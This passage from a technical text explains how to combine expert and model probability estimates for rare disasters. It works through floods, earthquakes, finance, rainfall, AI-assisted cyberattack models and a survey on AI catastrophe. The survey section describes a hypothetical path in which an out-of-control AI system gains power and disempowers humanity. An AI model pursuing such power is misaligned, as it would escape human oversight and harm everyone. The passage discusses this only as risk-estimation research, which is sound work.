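The difference is easiest to see by simulation. To draw a river level from the arithmetic pool, you toss a coin to choose a model and then draw a level from that model. To draw from the percentile average, you pick a rank, such as "the worst year in 20", look up the level for that rank in both models, and take the mean. The coin toss represents uncertainty about which model is right, and the percentile average leaves that uncertainty out. Moving the high model's mean from 6 metres to 60 would move the mean of the percentile average to 30 metres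 and leave its standard deviation at 1 metre.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves an inequality that shows how much spread is lost. The *variance* is the square of the standard deviation. For *n* equally weighted models with means μ₁ to μₙ, variances σ₁² to σₙ² and an overall mean of μ̄:

Var(arithmetic pool) = (1/*n*) Σσᵢ² + (1/*n*) Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)² ≥ (1/*n*) Σσᵢ² ≥ Var(percentile average)

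The variance of the arithmetic pool is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means. The variance of the percentile average is at most the average of the models' variances. For the river, the percentile average has a variance of 1, and the arithmetic pool has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, where the 9 is the variance of the models' means and reflects their disagreement.

Percentile averaging can also lose some of the spread within the models. If the low model had a standard deviation of 1 metre and the high model 3 metres, the average of their variances would be 5 square metres, but the percentile average would have a standard deviation of 2 metres and a variance of 4 square metres. The two variances match only when the models' distributions have the same width and shape.

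Cooke also connects this to the harmonic mean. A distribution's density at a value measures how concentrated its probability is around that value. Averaging percentiles gives a distribution whose density at each percentile is the harmonic mean of the models' densities at that percentile. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.0198, while their arithmetic mean is 0.5. Averaging return periods is biased towards the smaller probability in the same way.

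Medians depend less on the unit. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the models' probabilities gives the same distribution as taking the median of their percentiles. With an odd number of models the two always match, because the middle model stays in the middle whatever the unit. With an even number, the analyst has to average the middle two, so the result depends on the unit again. The four flood models, for example, have a median probability of 1 in 1,800 but a median return period of 5,500 years.

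### A test on 49 expert studies

A narrower distribution is a problem only if it understates the uncertainty. Cooke checked this on 49 studies, all from after 2006, in which 530 experts gave percentiles for uncertain quantities in their field. Across the studies, the experts also answered 580 check questions whose true answers the researchers knew. If a combined distribution is statistically accurate, about 5% of the true answers fall below its 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, and so on. The test computes how likely a mismatch at least as large as the observed one would be if the distribution were accurate, and rejects the distribution when that probability is below a threshold.

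| How the experts were combined | Studies rejected at 5% | Studies rejected at 0.1% | Average informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile average, equal weights | 28 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Arithmetic pool, equal weights | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Arithmetic pool, performance weights | 3 | 1 | 1.01 |

A distribution is more informative when it is more concentrated. Percentile averages were twice as informative as the equal-weighted pools, but the test rejected them in more than half the studies. Performance weights, which favour experts who did well on the check questions, produced pools that were about as concentrated as the percentile averages and far more accurate.

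Cooke devised the performance-weighting method, and this comparison evaluated it on the same questions that set its weights, which inflates its score. Neither point affects the comparison between the two equal-weighted rows. Each study had 7 to 21 check questions, too few to reveal mild overconfidence, so passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy, but failing it at the 0.1% level even with so few questions is strong evidence of inaccuracy.

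Percentile averaging also gave less accurate medians. The typical error of the averaged medians was 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the median of the equal-weighted pool. An expert whose median is thousands of times too high can greatly raise the mean of the medians, but can move only a limited share of the probability in a pool.

Two of the studies show how little warning an analyst gets that a percentile average will fail. In both, some experts' ranges didn't overlap at all, and the experts were about equally informative on average. In one, the percentile average was acceptable, with a mismatch that would arise by chance 45% of the time. In the other, the mismatch would arise by chance about 2 times in 10 billion, even though the equal-weighted pool did very well. Cooke concludes that nobody could have predicted the failure without the true answers, which analysts of rare disasters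 don't have.

### When a narrower forecast is better

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argue for averaging percentiles rather than probabilities. They show that the two methods always give the same mean and that the percentile average has the lower variance. They also compare the methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. The percentile average scored better both when the probability average was too wide and when it was too narrow.

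A narrower combination makes sense when each forecast already allows for its own error. Suppose two surveyors measure the height of a dam with instruments whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and each reports a normal distribution around the reading with that standard deviation. The mean of the two readings has an error with a standard deviation of only 0.71 metres. The percentile average has a standard deviation of 1 metre, which is too wide. The arithmetic pool is usually wider still, at about 1.2 metres, because it counts the instrument errors twice, once in each surveyor's distribution and again in the gap between the readings. Two such readings would differ by 6 metres or more only about once in 45,000 pairs, so a gap that large would suggest a faulty instrument.

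The river models differ because their standard deviation of 1 metre describes only how the river varies from year to year. It doesn't allow for the model being wrong, so the gap between the models is additional uncertainty that neither includes. Most models of rare disasters also leave out this uncertainty. Weather forecasts can be more like the surveyors' readings. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) uses percentile averaging to combine forecasts that have already been calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside their ranges as often as predicted.

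Cooke accepts percentile averaging for interpolation. Suppose experts estimate how far a plume of pollution spreads sideways, with a mean of 1 kilometre and a standard deviation of 0.2 at a point 10 kilometres downwind, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 at 20 kilometres. To estimate the spread at 15 kilometres, the two distributions could be averaged. The arithmetic pool has a standard deviation of 0.56, more than at either distance, which makes no sense for a point in between. The percentile average gives 0.25. Percentile averaging hides no disagreement here, because the two distributions describe different places and can both be right.

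Later tests on forecasts have had mixed results. Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison on the same economic survey with data up to 2023, scoring each forecast distribution by its distance from the outcome. Percentile averaging was 1.4% better for US inflation, 0.2% worse for US growth, and between 1.3% and 2.9% worse for growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area. On forecasts of weekly Covid deaths, it was 5.5% better for the United States as a whole but 5.0% worse on average across the national and state series, although it did better at the most extreme high percentiles. *CALQA* (2026) notes that even averaged percentile ranges were mostly too wide in data from the M4 forecasting competition.

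Taylor and Meng recommend choosing a method of averaging by checking past forecasts. They advise averaging percentiles if both methods' distributions have been too wide, and averaging probabilities if both have been too narrow. For cases in between, they propose averaging the curves along a slanted line, at an angle fitted to past data. This is sensible advice for inflation, which has an outcome every year, but it is no help with rare disasters.

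The closest test on dangerous tails comes from finance. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, combined 90 methods of forecasting the daily loss that a stock index exceeds on 2.5% of days, along with the average loss on those days. They ran four calibration tests for each of six indices over 1,800 days. Averaging probabilities passed every test on every index. Taking a simple average of the forecast losses, which is percentile averaging, failed one test on two indices and a different test on one index. Taylor and Wang conclude that the 90 methods as a group tended to underestimate risk. Averaging probabilities helps in that case because it gives a wider distribution.

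Averaging probabilities had a smaller advantage with fewer methods. When Taylor and Wang fitted the methods to 900 days of data instead of 1,800, averaging probabilities beat averaging losses by one percentage point of accuracy with 90 methods, but by only 0.2 points with six, and it was slightly behind with 14. These results concern ordinary bad days more than disasters, because a loss with a 2.5% chance of occurring each day happens about 45 times in 1,800 days.

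### Extreme rainfall in Montreal and Quebec City

The weights can matter as well as the unit. *Impact of combination methods on extreme precipitation projections* (Jessup, Mailhot and Pigeon, 2023) combines 24 climate models' projections of the heaviest daily rainfall of the year. It averages probabilities throughout and changes only the weights. One version weights the models equally, and the other four use weights that depend on how well each model matched actual rainfall from 2001 to 2020. The table gives the 95th percentile for those years, which is the 1-in-20-year rainfall.

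| Weights | Montreal | Quebec City |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 78.4 mm | 72.3 mm |
| Cooke's performance weights | 76.4 mm | 72.2 mm |
| Distance between modelled and real distributions | 77.4 mm | 71.3 mm |
| Bayesian averaging, first version | 70.0 mm | 70.1 mm |
| Bayesian averaging, second version | 69.3 mm | 70.0 mm |

The five figures for Quebec City are within about 3% of one another, while the highest figure for Montreal is 13% above the lowest. The weights given to one of the 24 models show how the Montreal methods came to differ. Of 20 observed yearly maximums, 7 fell between that model's 45th and 50th percentiles, where an accurate model would have about one. Cooke's method counts how many observations fall between percentiles, so it gave the model no weight. The Bayesian methods gave it a high weight because they compare modelled and observed rainfall in millimetres, and those differences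 were small. The unit mattered here too, because Cooke's method measured the misfit in probability rather than millimetres.

The choice also affected the projected increase in Montreal's 1-in-20-year rainfall. Under a high-emissions scenario, the increase between 2001–2020 and 2071–2090 was 10% with Cooke's weights and 22% with the first Bayesian version. Jessup and colleagues warn that using a single method can make an analyst overconfident, and suggest comparing at least one method of each kind.

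Part of that gap comes from the different starting points. A 10% rise from 76.4 mm gives about 84 mm, and a 22% rise from 70.0 mm gives about 85 mm. This calculation is rough because the percentages are regional averages. An engineer sizing a drain for the 2080s might find that the two methods nearly agree, while an insurer who scales up today's premiums by the projected percentage would get very different prices from them.

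## Averaging parameters before running the model

For the two river models, averaging the parameters gives a 0.13% chance that the river tops the flood wall, the same as averaging the percentiles did. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives 25%. Parameter averaging is tempting because the analyst runs the model only once and the report needs only one value for each input.

Averaging the parameters first gives the same result as averaging the outputs only if the model is linear, meaning that each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount. Suppose flood water does $200 million of damage per metre of depth, and two equally credible models predict depths of 1 and 3 metres. The mean damage is $400 million whether the analyst averages the depths or the damages. If the damage is instead $200 million times the square of the depth in metres, the two depths cause $200 million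 and $1,800 million of damage, with a mean of $1 billion. The mean depth of 2 metres causes only $800 million.

### Jensen's inequality

*Jensen's inequality* gives the direction of the error. If X is the uncertain input, f is the model and E means the weighted average, then whenever f curves upwards,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

so averaging the inputs first gives an answer that is too low. If f curves downwards, the answer is too high.

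Both errors can occur in one insurance policy. Suppose an insurer pays the first $100 million of a loss and a reinsurer, which insures insurers, pays the rest. One model predicts a loss of $50 million and the other $250 million. The insurer would pay $50 million or $100 million, and the reinsurer nothing or $150 million, so each would pay $75 million on average. Averaging the losses first gives $150 million, of which the insurer pays $100 million and the reinsurer $50 million. That overstates the insurer's average payment by a third and understates the reinsurer's by a third. Like the reinsurer's payment, the probability of a rare disaster tends to stay close to zero over most of the input's range and then climb steeply.

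For small disagreements, a standard approximation gives the size of the error:

E[f(X)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ f″(μ) σ²

Here μ is the mean of the input, σ² is its variance, and f″ measures how sharply the model curves at the mean. In the squared-depth example, f″ is 400 and the variance is 1, so the correction is $200 million, exactly the amount that averaging the depths left out.

The approximation also does fairly well on the earthquake formula from the first section, where averaging three values of *b* between 0.9 and 1.1 gave 1 in 1,000 a year. The correction raises that to 1 in 540, and the true mean of the three outputs is 1 in 480. A disagreement of 10% either way in *b* therefore about doubles the mean probability.

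### Two tails for one loss

The approximation fails further out in the tail, where the models disagree more. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds *x* million dollars is *x*^(−*a*), so a larger *a* means a thinner tail, and that in two equally weighted models, *a* is 1 and 3, respectively.

| Loss exceeds | Model with *a* = 1 | Model with *a* = 3 | Arithmetic pool | *a* averaged to 2 | Understated |
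|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 5 times |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 times |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1 million | 500 times |

The error is exactly ½(*x* + 1/*x*), so it grows with the loss. The second-order approximation gives errors by factors of 3.7, 12 and 25. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the largest losses, which a capital requirement depends on.

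Averaging the exponent is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, since *x*^(−2) is the square root of the product of *x*^(−1) and *x*^(−3). The same holds whenever the logarithm of the probability is linear in the parameter, as it is in the earthquake formula. In a logistic model, where the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, averaging the coefficients gives exactly the geometric pool. An analyst who averages such parameters has therefore, possibly without noticing, chosen the geometric mean over the arithmetic mean, which is a disputed choice.

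The answer also depends on which parameter the analyst averages. Some statisticians describe the same tail by 1/*a*, which is 1 for the first model and ⅓ for the second. The mean is ⅔, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.5 and puts the chance of losing more than $1 billion at 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in a million.

No single exponent can reproduce the arithmetic pool. The exponent needed to match it is 1.30 for a loss of $10 million, 1.15 for $100 million and 1.10 for $1 billion. It moves closer to the heavy-tailed model's exponent as losses grow, because the other model soon contributes almost nothing to the pooled probability.

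### When the same name means different things

Averaging a parameter also assumes that it means the same thing in every model. Suppose one flood model predicts overtopping from rainfall alone and another from rainfall and soil wetness. Heavy rain and wet soil tend to occur together, so the rainfall coefficient in the first model includes part of the effect of wet soil. The mean of the two rainfall coefficients describes neither model. The first model also has no coefficient for soil wetness, so an analyst who wants to average that coefficient usually enters zero for the first model.

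For this reason Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in *Model averaging in ecology*, average only the models' predictions, not their parameters. They make an exception for running one model under many starting conditions, as weather forecasters do. The parameters keep their meaning in that case, but the runs don't reflect any disagreement about the model's structure.

The averaged values can still be closer to the truth than any one model's estimate. Dormann and colleagues, in the supporting information to *Model averaging in ecology*, attribute this to a side effect of averaging. Picking the best-fitting model tends to exaggerate its coefficients, and averaging in zeros from models that lack a variable shrinks them toward zero. They advise anyone who wants that shrinkage to use a method designed for it.

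They also consider averaging coefficients an acceptable shortcut in many logistic models, because the curve is often close to straight. This is true for the common events ecologists usually study. If two models give 30% and 60%, averaging coefficients gives 44.5% and averaging predictions gives 45%. But if they give 1% and 0.01%, averaging coefficients gives 0.10% and averaging predictions gives 0.505%, about five times as much.

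### Six steps that must all happen

When a disaster has never happened, analysts often break it into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before, and multiply. Suppose six steps must all happen. One expert gives each step 90%, and another, with equal weight, gives each 20%. The first expert's estimates multiply to 53.1% and the second's to 0.0064%, so the average of their final answers is 26.6%. Averaging their estimates for each step before multiplying gives 55% per step and 2.8% for the disaster.

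The 2.8% is the mean over all 64 ways of assigning the six steps to the two experts. Only two of the 64 take every step from the same expert. The other 62 mix steps from both, and neither expert believes any of them. The first expert's own chain gets half the weight in an average of final answers but only 1/64 here.

Step-by-step averaging also ignores the evidence that earlier steps provide about which expert is right. Each expert's figure for the second step assumes that the first has happened. But if the first step happens, that is evidence for the expert who gave it 90%, whose weight rises from 50% to 82%. The pooled chance of the second step is then 77%. Updating the weights after each step gives chances of 55%, 77%, 87%, 89%, 90% and 90%, and multiplying them gives the same 26.6% as averaging the final answers. The step-by-step method instead uses 55% for every step.

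For two steps with uncertain probabilities *p* and *q*, the general rule is

E[*pq*] = E[*p*] × E[*q*] + Cov(*p*, *q*)

where the covariance is positive if experts who are high on one step tend to be high on the other. It can also be negative, and then averaging step by step overstates the risk.

Suppose two experts estimate the chance of an attack on a company's computers, which requires getting in and then taking control of the network. The first imagines a stolen password and gives entry an 80% chance and control 10%. The second imagines a flaw in a poorly guarded but important server and gives entry 10% and control 80%. Each expert's estimates imply an 8% chance that the whole attack succeeds, but averaging them step by step gives 45% for both steps, or about 20% overall. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, warns that experts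 asked about narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent scenario. Asking about the whole attack avoids this problem, but each expert then has to weigh many things at once.

Mixing steps across experts is right when the covariance is zero, meaning that learning who was right about one step would not help predict who was right about another. Suppose two hydrologists disagree about how often a reservoir fills, and two mechanics disagree about how often its gate jams. Neither hydrologist's view goes with a particular mechanic's, so all four pairings are equally plausible, and averaging each step and then multiplying gives the correct arithmetic pool. The condition fails when a general outlook, such as optimism about a whole technology, affects all of a person's answers.

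### A survey about AI catastrophe

In 2022, Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applied step-by-step mixing to a question of this kind. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that estimated the risk at about 15%. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, about a six-step path to catastrophe adapted from a model Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. The path starts from the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, and ends with an out-of-control system permanently disempowering humanity.

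| Step, given the ones before | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
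| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The six averages multiply to 18.7%, close to the 23.2% that respondents gave when he asked for the overall risk directly. He then allowed for uncertainty with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why nobody has found alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half the runs came out below 3%, and around 5% came out at 50% or more. The geometric mean of the odds across the runs was 1.6%, which became the headline figure. The arithmetic mean was about 9.65%.

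Bates explains the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% by how probabilities multiply. One low draw makes the whole product small, and a later high draw cannot raise it, because even a probability of 1 leaves the product unchanged.

That describes a typical run well, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic mean. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, independently. Multiplying the mean of 60% six times gives 4.7%. In a simulation, about two thirds of the runs come out at 0.8% or lower, but the mean of all the runs is still 4.7% because the rest are higher, including 1 in 64 at 100%. When the steps are independent, uncertainty spreads out the results without changing their arithmetic mean, but when each expert is consistently high or low across the steps, it raises the mean.

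So the fall must have come from how he computed the 18.7%. He had averaged the answers to each step using the geometric mean of the odds. Most of those answers were high, and this method pulls the average of high probabilities toward 100%. For 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the arithmetic mean is 83% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 99%. In the discussion under the essay, he supplied several other combinations that readers asked for.

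| How the survey answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Mix steps across people, then arithmetic mean of the runs | 9.65% |
| Mix steps across people, then geometric mean of the runs' odds | 1.6% |
| Keep each person's answers together, then arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
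| Keep each person's answers together, then geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The second and third rows agree, as they must when the steps are drawn independently. The last two rows keep each person's answers together. With the arithmetic mean, mixing answers across people cuts the risk from 17.3% to 9.65%, so independent sampling explains part of the drop. Switching to the geometric mean without mixing answers cuts it much further, from 17.3% to 2.3%. Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable, but missing answers are unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

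Mixing matters less for the geometric mean because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are paired. A geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would have been the same either way. The 18.7% and the 1.6% are both geometric means of odds, one taken before multiplying and the other after. They differ mostly because the odds were averaged at different points in the calculation, rather than because of uncertainty.

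### Objections and replies

One reader objected to the independence assumption with an example similar to the two experts above. One person gives every step a 10% probability and another gives every step 99%, so their final probabilities are one in a million and about 94%. The arithmetic mean is 47%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.4%. The reader thought that such a large gap must come from different views of how the world works, and that anyone who found the second person wrong about the first step should trust that person less on the rest.

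Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against the method. He preferred 0.4% as a summary because changing an estimate from 1% to one in a million barely changes the arithmetic mean. He also published the correlations between the answers. More were positive than chance would explain, but these mostly involved the step about safe systems being harder to build. The essay's conclusion held when he merged some steps into a shorter chain, so he thought moderate correlation would not overturn it.

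The table supports him only on the geometric mean, which falls by less than a third when the computer mixes people's answers. The arithmetic mean falls by almost half. Another reader pointed out that mixing may help if the answers are correlated because of errors in people's reasoning, such as general gloominess, but destroys information if the steps really are connected. The survey alone can't show which is true, but an AI that is hard to make safe seems likely to be hard to contain as well.

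Some objections concerned how the spread of probabilities was reduced to a single figure. By one reader's tally, 7.6% of the runs gave a risk above 35%. If the runs are taken as possible worlds, those runs alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe, so that chance can't be 1.6%. Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that the spread mattered more than any single figure.

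The comparison with alien civilisations, which gave the essay its title, has the same weakness. Bates quotes a thought experiment in which God tosses a coin and makes either 10 billion civilisations or none. The average of 5 billion is misleading because there is an even chance of finding nobody. That chance is a sharply curved function of the number of civilisations, so Jensen's inequality applies. In the AI survey, however, the output is already the probability that people want to know. As a reader pointed out, if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%.

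A few very low answers had a large effect on the result. When a reader suggested dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that he had overlooked. The sample was also small and came from online forums, so the figure could depend heavily on who answered.

Other critics objected to the chain of steps itself. If someone answers 50% to every question because they have no idea, the chain gives a risk of 1.6%, the same as the headline estimate. Any long chain would give a low risk for those answers, while a model with several separate routes to disaster would give a high one. Bates accepted that the structure of the model deserved its own study. He had found only one published model that put numbers on the steps, and he invited critics to publish others.

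Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a similar concern about a different model, in which catastrophe happens only if every layer of protection fails. Grossi argues that the relations between the layers make the overall risk higher than the low value someone might assume if they had no reason to favour any outcome at each layer.

### Carrying every value through

Parameter pooling avoids these problems if the analyst keeps each model's values together. In each run of the simulation, the analyst picks a model at random according to its weight and uses all of its parameters as a set. Over many runs, the average is

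E[f(θ)] = w₁f(θ₁) + w₂f(θ₂) + … + wₙf(θₙ)

where θ₁ is the first model's full set of parameters and w₁ is its weight. This is the arithmetic pool itself, so the analyst recovers exactly the figure that comes from running the models separately and averaging their outputs. For the six-step chain, that is again 26.6%. Writing the tail as *a* or as 1/*a* no longer makes any difference, because each value goes through the model on its own.

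Two models can be combined without a simulation, but one becomes useful when each model also has uncertain inputs, because the analyst can choose a model and then draw inputs from that model's own ranges. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists Monte Carlo simulation as the standard tool for this. The recorded results also preserve the models' disagreement, which averaging the inputs first would have removed.

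Analysts often replace the separate values with a smooth distribution, whose shape affects the result. In the tail example, they might let *a* take any value between 1 and 3 with equal probability, instead of only 1 or 3. The chance of losing more than $1 billion then falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 13,800, because most of the values in between give much thinner tails than *a* = 1. The smooth distribution is reasonable if the modellers think the truth could lie anywhere in the range, but wrong if the two values come from rival theories and neither allows the values in between.

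A careless choice of distribution for *a* can give impossible probabilities. A normal distribution with the correct mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1 puts 2.3% of its weight on negative values of *a*, which make larger losses more likely than smaller ones. Averaging over this distribution gives a "probability" of 403% for a loss above $100 million.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians often combine parameters by *hierarchical pooling*, also called partial pooling, which suits cases where the estimates can differ because each measures a different true value. Suppose twenty regions each have their own value of *b* in the earthquake formula. Analysing each region alone ignores useful data from the others, while using one value for all of them ignores real differences. A hierarchical model assumes that the regions' true values come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution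 and the individual values together.

In the simplest version, each region's estimate is a weighted mean of its own value and the average across regions:

estimate = *k* × own value + (1 − *k*) × average across regions, where *k* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true values between regions, and *s* is the standard error of the region's own estimate. Suppose the average is 1.0 and τ is 0.1. A region with few earthquakes might have an estimate of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.2. Then *k* is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 1.06. For a region with the same estimate but a standard error of 0.05, *k* is 0.8 and the pooled estimate is 1.24.

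The adjustment has a large effect on estimates for rare, large earthquakes. With *a* fixed at 4, the annual chance of a magnitude-7 earthquake is 1 in 126,000 if *b* is 1.3 and 1 in 2,600 if *b* is 1.06. For a new region with no record, the analyst should average the formula's results over the whole common distribution. If that distribution is normal, this gives about 1 in 270 a year, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the average value of *b*. The two differ because Jensen's inequality applies to hierarchical models too.

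The method assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes one region from the rest. It also assumes a shape for the common distribution. With only a few regions, the data provide little information about τ, so its estimate depends largely on the analyst's starting assumption. Above all, the parameter has to mean the same thing in every region.

Competing models of one hazard usually don't meet the first requirement for partial pooling, because their values can't all be right. The four flood models describe a single dam, and moving Model A's 1 in 100 towards the others would create a fifth model that nobody proposed. Evidence against Model A should lower its weight without changing its output. Partial pooling works better within a model, for example when a flood modeller uses records from neighbouring rivers to estimate an input for a river with a short record.

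The same reasoning can combine judgement with data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes Bayesian methods in which experts supply the starting belief about a parameter and new test results revise it. Because evaluations of new AI systems keep arriving, updating the estimate this way avoids repeating the whole survey after every release.

### Keeping each expert whole

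SaferAI used pooling by expert in a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models, each of which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. For the model of a ransomware attack on a small business, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how ten factors would change if attackers had AI systems at each of five levels of ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons and then answered again.

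For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each set of answers. In each run of the simulation, they picked one of the nine experts with equal probability and drew all the factors from that expert's distributions. The results are therefore a mixture of nine complete views, which recovers the arithmetic pool.

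They reject averaging the best guesses directly, because a best guess is usually the most likely value, which can be far below the mean when the distribution is lopsided. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. If an expert gives 1, 2 and 30, the mean is 6.5. Multiplying three such factors gives 8 with the best guesses and about 275 with the means.

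Their results have the same lopsided shape. In the human experts' distribution of total risk, the mean lies above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very bad cases drives the expected loss. Averaging each factor across experts would have lost the link between one expert's high answers on different factors, and would probably have made those cases rarer.

The team also had a language model give estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the factors are multiplied, modest disagreements in the same direction can add up to a large one in the total. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The simulated experts' totals were sometimes less than a tenth of the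 humans'.

Sampling by expert misses some dependences between the factors. Within one expert's answers, the model connects the factors through the AI's benchmark scores and the order of the attack's steps. An expert who suspects that all their answers might be too low has no way to express that, and drawing each factor separately makes it unlikely that all will come out high together. Murray and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

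The equal chances also gave every expert a weight of one ninth, regardless of the quality of their answers. One expert estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same estimates of a factor for an AI that could solve only the easiest test task and for one that could solve the hardest.

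## Setting the weights with little or no record of disasters

SaferAI's simulation gave its nine experts equal weight, and the four flood models have each had a weight of a quarter. An analyst could instead give more weight to the models that have predicted well, but the record for a rare disaster consists mostly of years without one.

### What a quiet record teaches

Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Model A gives a year without a flood a probability of 99%, and Model D gives it 99.999%. These are nearly the same, so a quiet year hardly changes the weights. For a year with a flood, the probabilities are 1% and 0.001%, so a single flood raises Model A's weight a thousandfold relative to Model D's.

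| Record at the dam | Weight of Model A | Weight of Model D | Average annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 0.28% |
| 30 years without a flood | 20% | 27% | 0.23% |
| 100 years without a flood | 11% | 31% | 0.14% |
| 360 years without a flood | 1% | 37% | 0.04% |
| One year, with a flood | 90% | 0.09% | 0.91% |

Thirty years without a flood lower the average by less than a fifth, and it takes about 360 such years to push Model A's weight below 1%. Quiet years distinguish even less between the optimistic models. After 1,000 of them, Model C would have a weight of 40% and Model D 44%, although their estimates differ tenfold. A flood in year 31 would raise the average to 0.88%, almost as high as it would be without the 30 quiet years.

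The space shuttle's record shows the same asymmetry. Suppose that, before the first launch, someone gave equal weight to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' 1 in 100,000. After 24 successful missions, the engineers' estimate would still have had 44% of the weight. After the loss of Challenger on the next flight, the odds in its favour would have been almost 800 to 1.

Years without a disaster provide little evidence about which model is right, so analysts usually score their models on milder events, such as ordinary high water, or on other questions with known answers. The methods below differ in how they do this and in whether they assume that one of the models is correct.

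### Equal weights

Equal weights require no record of disasters. Treating them as probabilities implies that one of the models is right and that each is equally likely to be the right one. Many people use equal weights without believing this, because estimated weights contain errors. Dormann and colleagues explain that these errors can cancel the benefit of averaging, so that estimated weights do no better than equal ones. They expect estimated weights to do better when many of the models are inadequate.

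Two simulation studies of flood estimates support simple approaches. *Model averaging versus model selection* (Okoli, Breinl and colleagues, 2018) estimated 1-in-100-year floods and found that a plain average varied about as much as averages with more complex weights. *A systematic comparison of statistical and hydrological methods for design flood estimation* found that choosing the best-fitting distribution often produced badly wrong estimates, while using several distributions, regardless of fit, produced far fewer such errors with similar accuracy overall.

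### Bayesian model averaging

*Bayesian model averaging* applies the update described above to models whose parameters are also uncertain. The analyst gives each model a starting weight and a starting distribution for its parameters. For each model, the analyst then works out how probable the whole record was, averaged over that distribution. The new weight is

*w*ₖ = P(record | model *k*) × starting weight of *k* / (the same product summed over all the models)

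and the combined forecast is the average of the models' forecasts with these weights.

Wong, Klufas and colleagues (2017), in *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard*, applied the method to storm surges at Delfzijl in the Netherlands, which has 137 years of tide records, and Norfolk in Virginia, which has 89. In their simplest model, the pattern of surges never changes. In the other three, one, two or all three of its parameters vary with the North Atlantic Oscillation, a swing in air pressure over the ocean. All four models started with equal weights. At Delfzijl the simplest ended with 42%, and the others, in order of increasing complexity, with 33%, 22% and 4%.

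So 137 years of data were not enough to show which model was best, even though they included every separate surge above a threshold exceeded on about one day in a hundred. Wong and colleagues found that estimates of the 100-year surge level became stable only with about 70 years of data. When they fitted the simplest model to 11 overlapping 30-year stretches of the Delfzijl record, its central estimate of that level ranged from 4.12 to 4.90 metres.

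Wong and colleagues' combined range shows that good weights don't protect against a poor choice of what to average. They took a weighted mean of surge levels drawn from each model, instead of drawing from one model at a time. At Delfzijl, this gave a 90% range of 4.40 to 4.89 metres for the 100-year level in 2016, compared with 4.27 to 5.10 for the simplest model. The paper is about underestimated tails, yet the upper end of its combined range is 16 to 25 centimetres below every individual model's. They attribute the narrowing to the models' agreement and to the smoothing effect of averaging. But if only one of the models is right, the combined range should be about as wide as the individual models' ranges.

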